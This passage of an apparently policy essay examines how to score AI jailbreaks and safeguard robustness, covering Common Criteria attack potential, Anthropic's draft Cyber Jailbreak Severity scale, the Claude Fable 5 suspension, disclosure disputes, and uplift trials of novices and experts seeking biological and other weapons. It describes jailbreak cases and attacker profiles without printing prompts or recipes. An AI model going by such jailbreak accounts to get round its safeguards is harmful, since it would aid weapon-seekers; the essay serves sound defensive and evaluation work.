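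The second conclusion causes a problem for scoring. Suppose a free model can do the expert's part of attack B. Its operator is a layman and the equipment is standard, so the attack loses its 6 points for expertise and the total falls from 14 to 8. The safeguard now fails at every level, although nobody has published a jailbreak for it. The Common Criteria methodology already allows for free tools replacing expertise, but somebody has to write each tool for a particular weakness. A general helper model could lower the score of many attacks on the day of its release.

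The evidence that a model's resistance to attack depends on its capability is mixed. Panfilov and colleagues found a close relationship between the two, but only after excluding four early Llama models, which resisted attacks much better than their capability scores predicted. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies reports that capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks, and the summary of the talk attributes safety gains to engineering investment. FAR.AI's results also suggest that capability plays a limited role, since all four models in its main comparison were flagships, yet the cost of attacking them differed more than a hundredfold.

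The difference may come from who did the attacking. Most of the targets in the 2025 study were open models without a developer's outer classifiers, and all the attackers were AI models that many targets could outmatch. AISI used human experts against leading commercial systems. There, the safeguards the developer had built around the model probably mattered more than the model's capability. A developer shouldn't assume that its next model will be safer just because it is more capable.

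"Expertise" would therefore have to describe a person together with the best helper model they could get. An evaluator could rate a novice working with a named, freely available model and put a date on the score. When a better model came out, the evaluator would repeat the attack with it. This is more work than rating a person's qualifications, but it tests the safeguard against the kind of attacker it is likely to face.

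### A pass rule for a system that sometimes fails

Under the Common Criteria, a product fails if a single attack succeeds with a score below the required one. This rule is reasonable for a smart card, where an attack either extracts the key or doesn't. If it were applied strictly to AI models, all of them would probably fail, since AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security explain in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) that developers train a neural network on examples instead of writing its rules. Nobody can therefore be entirely sure that the network will behave correctly, even when no one is attacking it, and proving formally that it will is extremely difficult, if not impossible.

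A model that refuses a request may answer it when asked again. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, and it refused every one, which would be a perfect score on a test that makes each request only once. When they repeated each request 100 times in exactly the same words, one of their automated judges found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

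Biometrics offers a precedent, because fingerprint readers and face scanners also make mistakes, and attackers try to fool them with fakes such as printed photographs and silicone fingers. ISO/IEC 19989 adapts Common Criteria evaluation to biometric systems, and one of its parts covers detecting these fakes. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes logging in without passwords, takes a similar approach to certifying biometric components. It sorts fakes into levels by the time, skill and equipment needed to make them. A laboratory makes several kinds of fake from the lower levels and presents each kind to the component many times. The component passes if it accepts less than a set share of each kind.

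Two features of this rule would suit AI safeguards. The limit applies to each kind of fake separately, so a scanner can't make up for accepting masks by rejecting photographs very well. The certification also limits how often the scanner may reject its rightful owner, so a scanner that never unlocks can't pass.

AI safeguards need the second limit just as much. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rates models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, known jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers across eight open models from 11 percent to almost 19 percent, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Those three may have been robust, or they may have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, even when the request was harmless. Testing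 them with harmless questions in the same format would show which explanation is right.

The precedent fits less well for repeated attempts. A phone typically stops accepting fingerprints after a few failures and asks for a passcode. If a fake succeeds 5 percent of the time and the phone allows five tries, a thief's chance of unlocking it is about 23 percent. With 90 tries it would be 99 percent. A rule for AI would therefore have to limit the chance of success over as many attempts as a real attacker could make before being banned, and the tester would have to make that many attempts.

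Showing that a safeguard rarely fails also takes a lot of testing. If 300 independent attacks all fail, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the attacks' true success rate is below about 1 percent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 failed attacks. Each kind of attack in each domain needs its own set of tests, so the total grows quickly. Running many tests is one of the few things that is easier with AI models than with fingerprint readers, because a tester can send thousands of prompts automatically, while fingerprint laboratories have to make every fake by hand.

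The rule must also specify which judge decides whether an answer counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested one method of attack on three models. A judge that only checked for the wording of a refusal counted 96 percent of cases as successes, while one that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted fewer than 3 percent. Many of the supposed successes didn't answer the request. Franco (2026), in an automated test of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, counted a jailbreak only if most of a panel of three judge models confirmed it. That removes many false alarms, but a strict panel may also reject real successes, as FAR.AI's judges did. With a limit of 1 or 2 percent, errors of that size could decide whether a safeguard passes, so a certification body would have to choose the judge and measure its error rate before testing began.

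## Scales that rate how serious a jailbreak is

Two jailbreaks can both pass the strictest judge and still differ greatly in the harm they make possible. In June 2026, a dispute over how serious one jailbreak was left all users of a leading model without access for more than two weeks.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Like the later 5.1 versions, they are one model with different safeguards. Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work.

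On June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national from both models, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

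According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable's users regained access on July 1. The controls lasted 18 days, which news accounts round differently. Bove (2026), in *Fortune*, gives two weeks, while The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) gives about two and a half weeks.

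A report by Amazon researchers triggered the order. They had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the day the order came, says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company disagreed that a narrow jailbreak should be grounds for recalling a model, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases.

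Anthropic mainly argued that weaker models could do the same. By June 30, it had found in its own tests that at least three, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models, so anyone else with Amazon's report can repeat the tests. The government's public explanation doesn't settle the matter. Bove quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

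Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) verified that figure. Anthropic says only that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree they are "extraordinarily strong".

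Requests that the classifier blocks go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. So if Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the fix keeps very little from an attacker.

Anthropic says Fable's classifiers have a "safety margin" because they deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. A minor jailbreak gets a response to a request within that margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one is the most serious. Anthropic classified Amazon's finding as minor. But the company had defined these categories itself, and the government had no agreed standard for when to act.

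### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

In early July Anthropic published a draft of such a standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Available tools or weaker models do as well | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
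| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort turns the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public |

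The assessor scores capability gain first. If the score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, or "informational". Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, where 1 is low, 2 medium, 3 high and 4 critical. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) gives a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks as an example of CJS-4, and a database attack found in common tutorials as an example of CJS-0.

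The assessor can then raise the level but not lower it. For example, a narrow and unreliable jailbreak would lose points for breadth and ease, but the assessor can raise its level if it turns up a critical new flaw in widely used software. The assessor can also raise the level if the developer can't fix the problem soon, or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another unfixed one.

Risk is usually closer to harm multiplied by likelihood than to their sum. Adding points for harm and ease still amounts to multiplying, because Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If, for illustration, each point doubles the quantity behind it, a jailbreak with 3 points for capability gain and 1 for ease comes to 2³ × 2¹ = 16, the same as one with 1 and 3. When points are added this way, zero gain needs its own rule, because otherwise a completely useless jailbreak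 could collect points for being public and easy to use.

### The same output on different dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. In two of its hypothetical cases, somebody jailbreaks a model that month and the model finds the flaw when no other tool can. Anthropic rates both as more severe than the last case, in which a present-day model finds the same flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

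By the same rule, Amazon's jailbreak would presumably be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of the weaker models are right. It could get any rating on the scale if they are wrong, so the whole June argument is about one axis.

Some of the developers' capability thresholds use a past year as the baseline. A current baseline makes more sense for deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak, because stopping a model from finding what any free scanner can already find protects nobody.

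Rating a jailbreak by its capability gain over a baseline that includes other companies' models creates an awkward incentive. If one developer releases a capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every other developer's models are rated less severe. Several developers with equally weak safeguards could each cite the others' models and report a capability gain of zero, even though together they had made the capability available. Assessors would at least need a rule for whether a rival's model counts toward the baseline when an attacker has to jailbreak it too.

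The baseline also affects what Fable refuses. Anthropic aims to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, and to permit much of the rest because defenders need it. The range of searches worth blocking should therefore shrink as other models improve.

### Skill in the field and skill with language models

The draft separates two kinds of expertise that the Common Criteria would put under one heading. Capability gain concerns skill in the harmful field, here cyberattacks, and whether the output helps people who already have it or only beginners. Ease of weaponization concerns the skill with language models needed to get the jailbreak to work.

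A jailbreak can score high on ease of use and low on the skill level of its output, or the reverse. For example, one prompt might let anyone who pastes it into a chatbot get a beginner's explanation of how attackers scan a network, but a professional would gain nothing from it. Another jailbreak might take a skilled prompter dozens of attempts and then produce work at the level of a good professional attacker. Assessors who had only one "expertise" score would have to decide whether it described the skill needed to use the jailbreak or the skill shown in its output.

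The two skills also affect attack B, the invented three-week attack from the scoring exercise. Its score fell from 14 to 1 after publication because copying a prompt takes no skill with language models. But the score doesn't measure whether the person who copies the prompt has the field skill to use the answer. That skill can matter even when the model does most of the work. If a jailbroken model produces twenty possible vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker has to identify those two. Anthropic lowers the capability gain in such cases because the attacker still has to supply that judgment.

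This axis may need changing before anyone uses it for biological weapons. Expert-level output can score the full 4 points whoever receives it, but help that is useful only to novices scores less. That seems reasonable for cyberattacks, where experts can do great damage and beginners already have many free tools. With known biological weapons, a main concern is the large number of novices. The draft would underrate a jailbreak that taught specialists nothing but brought thousands of novices a little closer to a weapon, even though such a jailbreak could be among the worst.

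### Rating a flaw or rating a product

Attack potential and CJS both add up points, but their scores run in opposite directions:

| | Attack potential | Cyber Jailbreak Severity |
|---|---|---|
| What it rates | A product's resistance, through the attacks that succeed | One jailbreak |
| Meaning of a high score | The attack is hard | The jailbreak is serious |
| Harm | Not scored | Capability gain and breadth |
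| Effort to find the method | Identification | Discoverability |
| Effort to use a known method | Exploitation | Ease of weaponization |

The last row is a close match because Anthropic scores ease of weaponization from the point where the attacker already has the "recipe", much as ENISA treats exploitation as starting from a finished script.

Discoverability matches identification less well, because it also depends on who knows about the jailbreak. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak in an hour and reports it in confidence. Under the smart-card rules, the evaluator would count the hour. Under the CJS draft, confidentiality can bring the score down to zero, but a jailbreak that is very easy to find is supposed to get full points. It would be safer to ignore the confidentiality, since someone else could also find the jailbreak in an hour.

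Better public tools lower both the Common Criteria attack potential score and the jailbreak severity score. The product's rating gets worse because the attack is easier, but the jailbreak counts as less serious because the attacker gains less from it. A model could therefore fail a Common Criteria test because of a jailbreak rated CJS-0.

A CJS level can be assigned only after someone finds a jailbreak, so it can't show how well a model resists jailbreaks. Measuring that requires testing, as FAR.AI did with four models. Test results and known jailbreaks can still disagree. FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that a universal jailbreak has gotten the model to help with cyberattacks.

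### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal and other scores

On November 10, 2026, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own system for grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria correspond closely to three of Anthropic's axes.

The Frontier Model Forum could bring in companies that Anthropic didn't name as partners in its draft. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Membership doesn't commit them to using the scale. It is unclear whether the scale covers biological and chemical weapons, although the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists a workstream on AI and biology as well as one on cybersecurity.

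0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses a formula that gives 25 percent of the weight to the share of vendors a jailbreak affects, 15 percent to the share of models, 30 percent to the share of subjects it works on, and 30 percent to the fidelity of the output. For example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors earns 1.5 of a possible 2.5 points. If it also affects seven of ten models (1.05 points), works on two of three subjects (2 points), and has 80 percent fidelity (2.4 points), its total is 6.95 out of 10.

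The formula has no term for uplift, so the same jailbreak could score 6.95 out of 10 on it and still be rated CJS-0 if free tools did the job equally well. The security nonprofit OWASP is working on another system, AIVSS, which covers AI vulnerabilities in general. Resilient Cyber, written by a founding member of that project, warns that developers and regulators could end up with scales that nobody can convert into one another.

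### What software security learned from severity scores

The CJS scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. Resilient Cyber argues that CVSS is useful as a common language but has been a poor guide to which flaws to fix first. The score measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether an attacker can reach the affected machine.

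Research cited in the post found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A later system, EPSS, predicts the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. According to the post, organizations using EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work. The US cybersecurity agency has dropped CVSS as the basis for federal repair deadlines and now uses a decision procedure that takes such circumstances into account.

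Some of this criticism applies less to AI models that run on a developer's own servers. Software flaws are hard to prioritize partly because thousands of organizations must each decide which patches to install. A developer can fix a jailbreak once for every user and search its own records to see whether anyone has used it. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly to investigate jailbreaks. Its response plan also takes into account whether a jailbreak is being used. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks. For that class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

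The objection that severity depends on circumstances is harder to answer. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot may only embarrass its owner, while the same jailbreak on a model that controls a company's servers could shut the company down. Resilient Cyber expects most organizations to skip adjusting the score to their own situation, as they did with CVSS. The developer can't easily adjust it for them because it may not know what they have connected to the model.

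### Who assigns the score

Even a good severity scale doesn't help much if the company being graded assigns the scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers rate reported jailbreaks themselves, often using rubrics that the person reporting can't see, and that one company may treat a finding as top severity while another shows little interest. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. According to the article, companies listen but, despite this working relationship, "contest severity" and decide alone how quickly to update their safeguards. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI (now SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

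Developers have a clear incentive to play down jailbreak findings, since they like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing. People who look for jailbreaks aren't neutral about severity either, because they want others to take their findings seriously.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want other developers to join in and extend it beyond cyberattacks. The rule against lowering a level helps somewhat, because a developer can't argue the total down afterward. But the developer can still choose the scores that go into the total, and a zero for capability gain ends the assessment. Anthropic and the government would also have had to agree on capability gain in June.

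Barton-Cooper and Gleave want outsiders to have a say in the grading, as they do under the Common Criteria. In the short term, researchers could appeal to an independent expert. A developer that overruled the expert would need its leadership's approval and would have to include the case in published statistics. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive the reports, grade them and notify every affected company at once. Participating developers would fund its bounties, so, like Common Criteria laboratories, it would still depend partly on money from the companies whose models it graded.

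## Do the classes fit people who seek help with weapons?

The harm from a jailbreak depends partly on who gets hold of it. IEC 62443 sorts attackers as though skill, resources and motivation always rise together. That assumption is a poor fit for the few groups and individuals known to have pursued biological weapons, though it may be a fair simplification for people who break into control systems.

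### Four cases

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, set out in the early 1990s to hasten the apocalypse. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes its biological weapons program as the most extensive non-state program discovered so far. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its leaders were certainly motivated, and about a dozen of them personally carried out attacks and other crimes.

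The head of the cult's biological program had done doctoral work in virology, but the program needed someone used to working with bacteria. The cult lacked this tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and can't easily write down. It released large quantities of its product around Tokyo, apparently without making anyone ill. One member reportedly fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms.

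The same cult, Aum, killed people with sarin, a nerve agent. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of Aum, explained the difference at a launch event covered in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He said someone with the right training can follow a recipe for chemical weapons, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". A single skill rating for Aum would be wrong for at least one of its programs.

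In 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to US news organizations and Congress, killing five people. According to the FBI, the sender was a lone scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory, but the suspect died before any trial, so no court has tested that claim. If the FBI is right, the attacker had expert skill and needed hardly any money, because the laboratory already had the materials and equipment. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports that participants in a Swiss project considered the letters the only large-scale misuse of research up to that time.

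The Soviet Union's program had far more of everything. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the program developed agents with properties not previously seen in nature. But even governments can have trouble turning money into skill, because secrecy makes it hard for senior officials to check what their laboratories report.

More recently, in January 2025, an attacker who had used a chatbot set off an explosive device in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, leaving one person dead and seven injured. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites a report that this was the first time anyone on US soil had used ChatGPT to help build such a device. The attacker apparently got answers without a jailbreak. The device was an ordinary explosive, so the case is weak evidence about biological or chemical weapons.

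The table places each case on the IEC scales. The placements are rough, and "skill" here means skill in making the weapon.

| Case | Skill | Resources | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum's biological program | Partial: IEC SL 2 or 3 | Millions of dollars: IEC SL 4 | High: IEC SL 4 |
| Anthrax letters, by the FBI's account | Expert: IEC SL 3 or 4 | Little money but a full laboratory: IEC SL 2 to 4 | Uncertain |
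| Soviet program | Expert: IEC SL 3 or 4 | A government's: IEC SL 4 | High: IEC SL 4 |
| Las Vegas attack | Probably generic: IEC SL 2 | Low: IEC SL 2 | High: IEC SL 4 |

Only the Soviet program clearly fits a single level. Placing Aum at IEC SL 4 because of its money would overstate its biological skill. IEC SL 2 would be closer to its skill but would not reflect the cult's wealth or persistence. Aum dismantled its weapons facilities in 1990, when it expected a police raid, and started again two years later. It kept trying after several attacks failed.

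Four cases are too few to show how often people have some of the traits without the others. They also leave out any program that stayed secret and anyone who gave up before the police noticed.

### Attackers who already have what they came for

In ordinary security, an attacker uses capability to get something else, as a burglar uses a cutting torch to get jewels from a safe. Someone who jailbreaks an AI model for help with a weapon is seeking capability itself, like a burglar who breaks into a safe to steal a cutting torch. The burglars best able to open that safe would already own a torch and have the least use for another.

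Those most able to get around a model's safeguards tend to need its help least. This is clearest for a state program, which can hire people to find jailbreaks or steal the model but already employs weapons scientists. A novice needs far more help and is less able to get it, unless somebody shares a working jailbreak. The pattern is weaker for individuals in between, because expertise in the relevant field and skill at jailbreaking are separate.

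If the pattern holds, a safeguard that stops everyone except state programs may prevent most of the harm that any safeguard could, because state programs might be the attackers whose plans the model changes least. An industrial operator, by contrast, would usually expect the attackers who get past such a defense to be the most dangerous.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, compares a harmful outcome to a gate that each actor climbs toward on a ladder. The gate's height represents how difficult the outcome is to achieve, regardless of its severity. The rungs are resources such as expertise, money, laboratories, materials and staff. Most actors start with some of the rungs. A model can add some of the missing ones, for example by writing code or working out why an experiment failed, but it can't add physical ones.

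Aum had what money could buy but lacked several other things it needed to make a weapon. Bleek thinks the biological program had so many problems that solving one would probably have left the cult facing the next, so a chatbot that corrected a single mistake might have made little difference. For an employee of a well-equipped laboratory who lacks one piece of knowledge, supplying that piece could be enough. How much a model helps depends on whether it supplies everything the person still lacks, and counting the things it supplies wouldn't show this.

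The number of steps in an attack also affects who is most likely to be behind it. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. Powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step, but there are far fewer powerful actors than weak ones. A successful attack most likely comes from a powerful actor when the chain is long, but weaker actors can quickly become the likelier source as it gets shorter.

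Suppose there are a thousand weak actors for every strong one, and a weak actor succeeds at each step of an attack 30 percent of the time while a strong one succeeds 90 percent of the time. If an attack takes ten steps, successful attacks by strong actors outnumber those by weak ones about 59 to 1. If it takes four, successful attacks by weak actors outnumber those by strong ones about 12 to 1. An AI system that removed whole steps, perhaps by running laboratory equipment itself, would therefore increase weak actors' share of successful attacks, even if it removed the same steps for strong actors.

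### Why experts and states might gain more

Actors who need less help can still gain more from it. CSIS summarizes a September 2025 paper in which David Allison and Stephen Herzog argue that AI may lower technical barriers for states that already have nuclear scientists, suitable industry or civilian nuclear facilities. Models might help such a state with design, procurement and sharing specialist knowledge between teams, and might make a secret program harder to detect. An ordinary person gets no comparable benefit, because a chatbot can't supply enriched uranium.

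This argument is about what AI could do, and CSIS cites no nuclear program that has gained in this way. AI may also help inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency is exploring machine learning for analyzing satellite images and verification data, though CSIS expects commercial AI to advance faster than international monitoring.

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, make a similar argument about biology. They say that a state may gain little relative to what it can already do, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when the state also has specialists, private data and automated laboratories. They treat insiders as a separate risk because an insider can bypass the checks that stop other people, which makes safeguards on the model less effective.

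The table below shows the difference between relative and absolute gains, using estimates from Righetti (2025), *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. The paper divides potential lone attackers into people with laboratory PhDs in biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. It estimates how many in each group could make a virus in a laboratory today, and how many could if future AI systems could coach them well in both laboratory work and attack planning. The last two columns multiply the central estimates for group size, ability and intent, leaving out the chance that somebody stops the attacker.

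| Group | People | Able today | Able with AI coaching | Attempts a year by able people, today | Attempts a year, with AI coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory PhDs | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.006 | 0.132 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.002 | 0.040 |

The laboratory PhDs' chances rise the most in absolute terms, by 20 percentage points, compared with less than one point for people in the last group. But the PhDs' chances only double, while everyone else's rise tenfold. The danger from each group also depends on its size. The PhDs account for about half of the expected attempts today and about a tenth in the AI scenario.

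The AI figures describe a scenario that Righetti assumed, and nobody has measured them. The whole model puts the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic at 0.15 percent today and about 1 percent in the scenario, where the range is 0.15 to 13 percent. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar central estimates, also with wide ranges. The model leaves out attacks by states, which Righetti says need a separate analysis.

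Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, say AI companies concentrate so much on a lone terrorist with a virus that state and group threats remain "dangerously under-examined". That is a good reason to study what states could gain, but a weaker reason to design safeguards around them, because a state can train its own model or download one. In late 2025, AISI reported that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A weapons program that expects to run for years could wait for open models to catch up.

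### Trials with novices

Controlled trials can test some of these claims, usually by comparing a group that has a model and the internet with a group that has only the internet. Two early trials, an OpenAI study of GPT-4 with 100 participants and a RAND exercise using models from 2023, found no statistically significant effect, according to Chan and colleagues.

Later results depend heavily on whether the work happens on a computer or in a laboratory. The 4.7-fold gain in odds that AISI found for non-experts was for writing a protocol for recovering a virus. A 4.7-fold gain in odds means a smaller gain in the success rate. If 20 percent of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, the rate for the group with models would be about 54 percent. AISI doesn't name the models, but its report covers releases up to October 2025. AISI normally calls a protocol feasible if it contains every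 essential component, and it tested some protocols in a laboratory to validate its scoring.

Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a similar advantage across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had also done four of the sets, and the novices with models beat them on three. The study used several models, none newer than its publication in February 2026.

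Almost 90 percent of Zhang's participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the models' safeguards, so getting it took little or no jailbreak skill. The models also often did better alone than when a novice was using them, so getting good work out of a model seems to take some skill even when it doesn't refuse.

The laboratory results are much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked through five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. About half could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added for the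 last two weeks, and all ran without safety classifiers.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with no effect or a fairly large one, but it probably rules out a gain as large as those on computer-based tasks.

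People with models did get further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and they finished one task about six days sooner. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video demonstrates a technique better. Heavy users of the models did no better on the one task where the researchers could test this. AISI, by contrast, reports that novices in its internal laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with the model, but it gives no figures.

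The trial's participants also started with much of what the classes grade. They had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials or avoid attention. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Someone without those advantages would presumably have done worse, with or without a model. But a determined attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, and current models are more capable than those of mid-2025.

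*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger written trial with an Amazon model that hadn't yet been released. The 527 participants planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring range, and appeared both when people wrote a new plan with the model and when they revised an old one.

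Only the radiological plans met that standard, and the biological ones showed the least uplift. But experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19 percent of the biological plans and 69 percent of the chemical ones. Expert-quality answers evidently don't always produce much better plans, which is a problem for tests that assess only the answers. Amazon then strengthened the model's safeguards, and in a repeat of the test no domain exceeded the thresholds.

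The trial also had an unusually precise attacker class. For three of the four weapon types, participants needed at least one relevant college course but couldn't have completed a degree in the subject. The nuclear group had no minimum. Participants in the other three groups played a lone attacker with $7,500, while those in the nuclear group played a smuggler with $75,000. A developer could reuse this definition but couldn't extend the results to people above or below the limits.

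Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a much smaller trial with newer models. Twenty novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's Beam or Kimi K3. The difference between the models was not statistically significant, and Reflection concludes that neither offers novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no control group using the internet alone and a single outlier had a large effect on the averages. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

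### Trials with experts

The limited evidence from trials doesn't support the prediction that experts gain less from models than novices, which should hold if capable attackers need models least. In OpenAI's GPT-4 study, half of the participants were biologists with PhDs and half were students. Access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant.

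Anthropic has reported larger effects with newer models. In a 2025 trial, PhD-level biologists scored almost twice as high on a virus reconstruction task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial connected with Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists wrote protocols for a catastrophic scenario. Those with models averaged 0.64 of the available score, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. No protocol was fully workable. Both trials were also tests of written work, and no published trial appears to have measured how much experts gain in a laboratory.

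Hong and colleagues suggest that experts might benefit because they can ask precise questions and recognize wrong answers, while a novice may follow bad advice for days. Experts also have gaps in their knowledge. Chan and colleagues cite a test of virology troubleshooting in which the leading model answered 43.8 percent of questions correctly, compared with 22.1 percent for virologists working in their own specialties. A biologist moving into a neighboring field may have even more to learn from a model.

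The largest gains may therefore go to people with intermediate skill, who know enough to use a model's help but not enough to do without it. Chan and colleagues think people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices. This is a guess, because no trial has given the same task and the same model to novices, graduates and specialists. If it is right, uplift rises and then falls as an attacker's skill increases, and a ladder of four levels can't represent that.

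### Splitting the classes

The labels "novice", "skilled individual" and "state program" each cover people who would pose quite different problems for a safeguard. Rating four traits separately would be better: skill in the relevant field, skill at jailbreaking, access to materials and laboratories, and persistence. NIST's draft guidance already suggests assessing something close to the first three, along with available time. Persistence includes available time, but also whether people continue after a failed experiment or a banned account.

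The profiles below are examples of how the traits might combine.

| Profile | Field skill | Jailbreak skill | Access to materials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual novice | Low | Can copy a published jailbreak | None | Low |
| Determined novice | Low or basic | Can copy and adapt one | Whatever one person can buy | High |
| Expert insider | High | Often low | A working laboratory | Varies |
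| Jailbreak specialist | Low | High | None | High, at least with prompts |
| Wealthy group with gaps | Uneven | Can hire it | Extensive | High |
| State program | High | High | Extensive | High |

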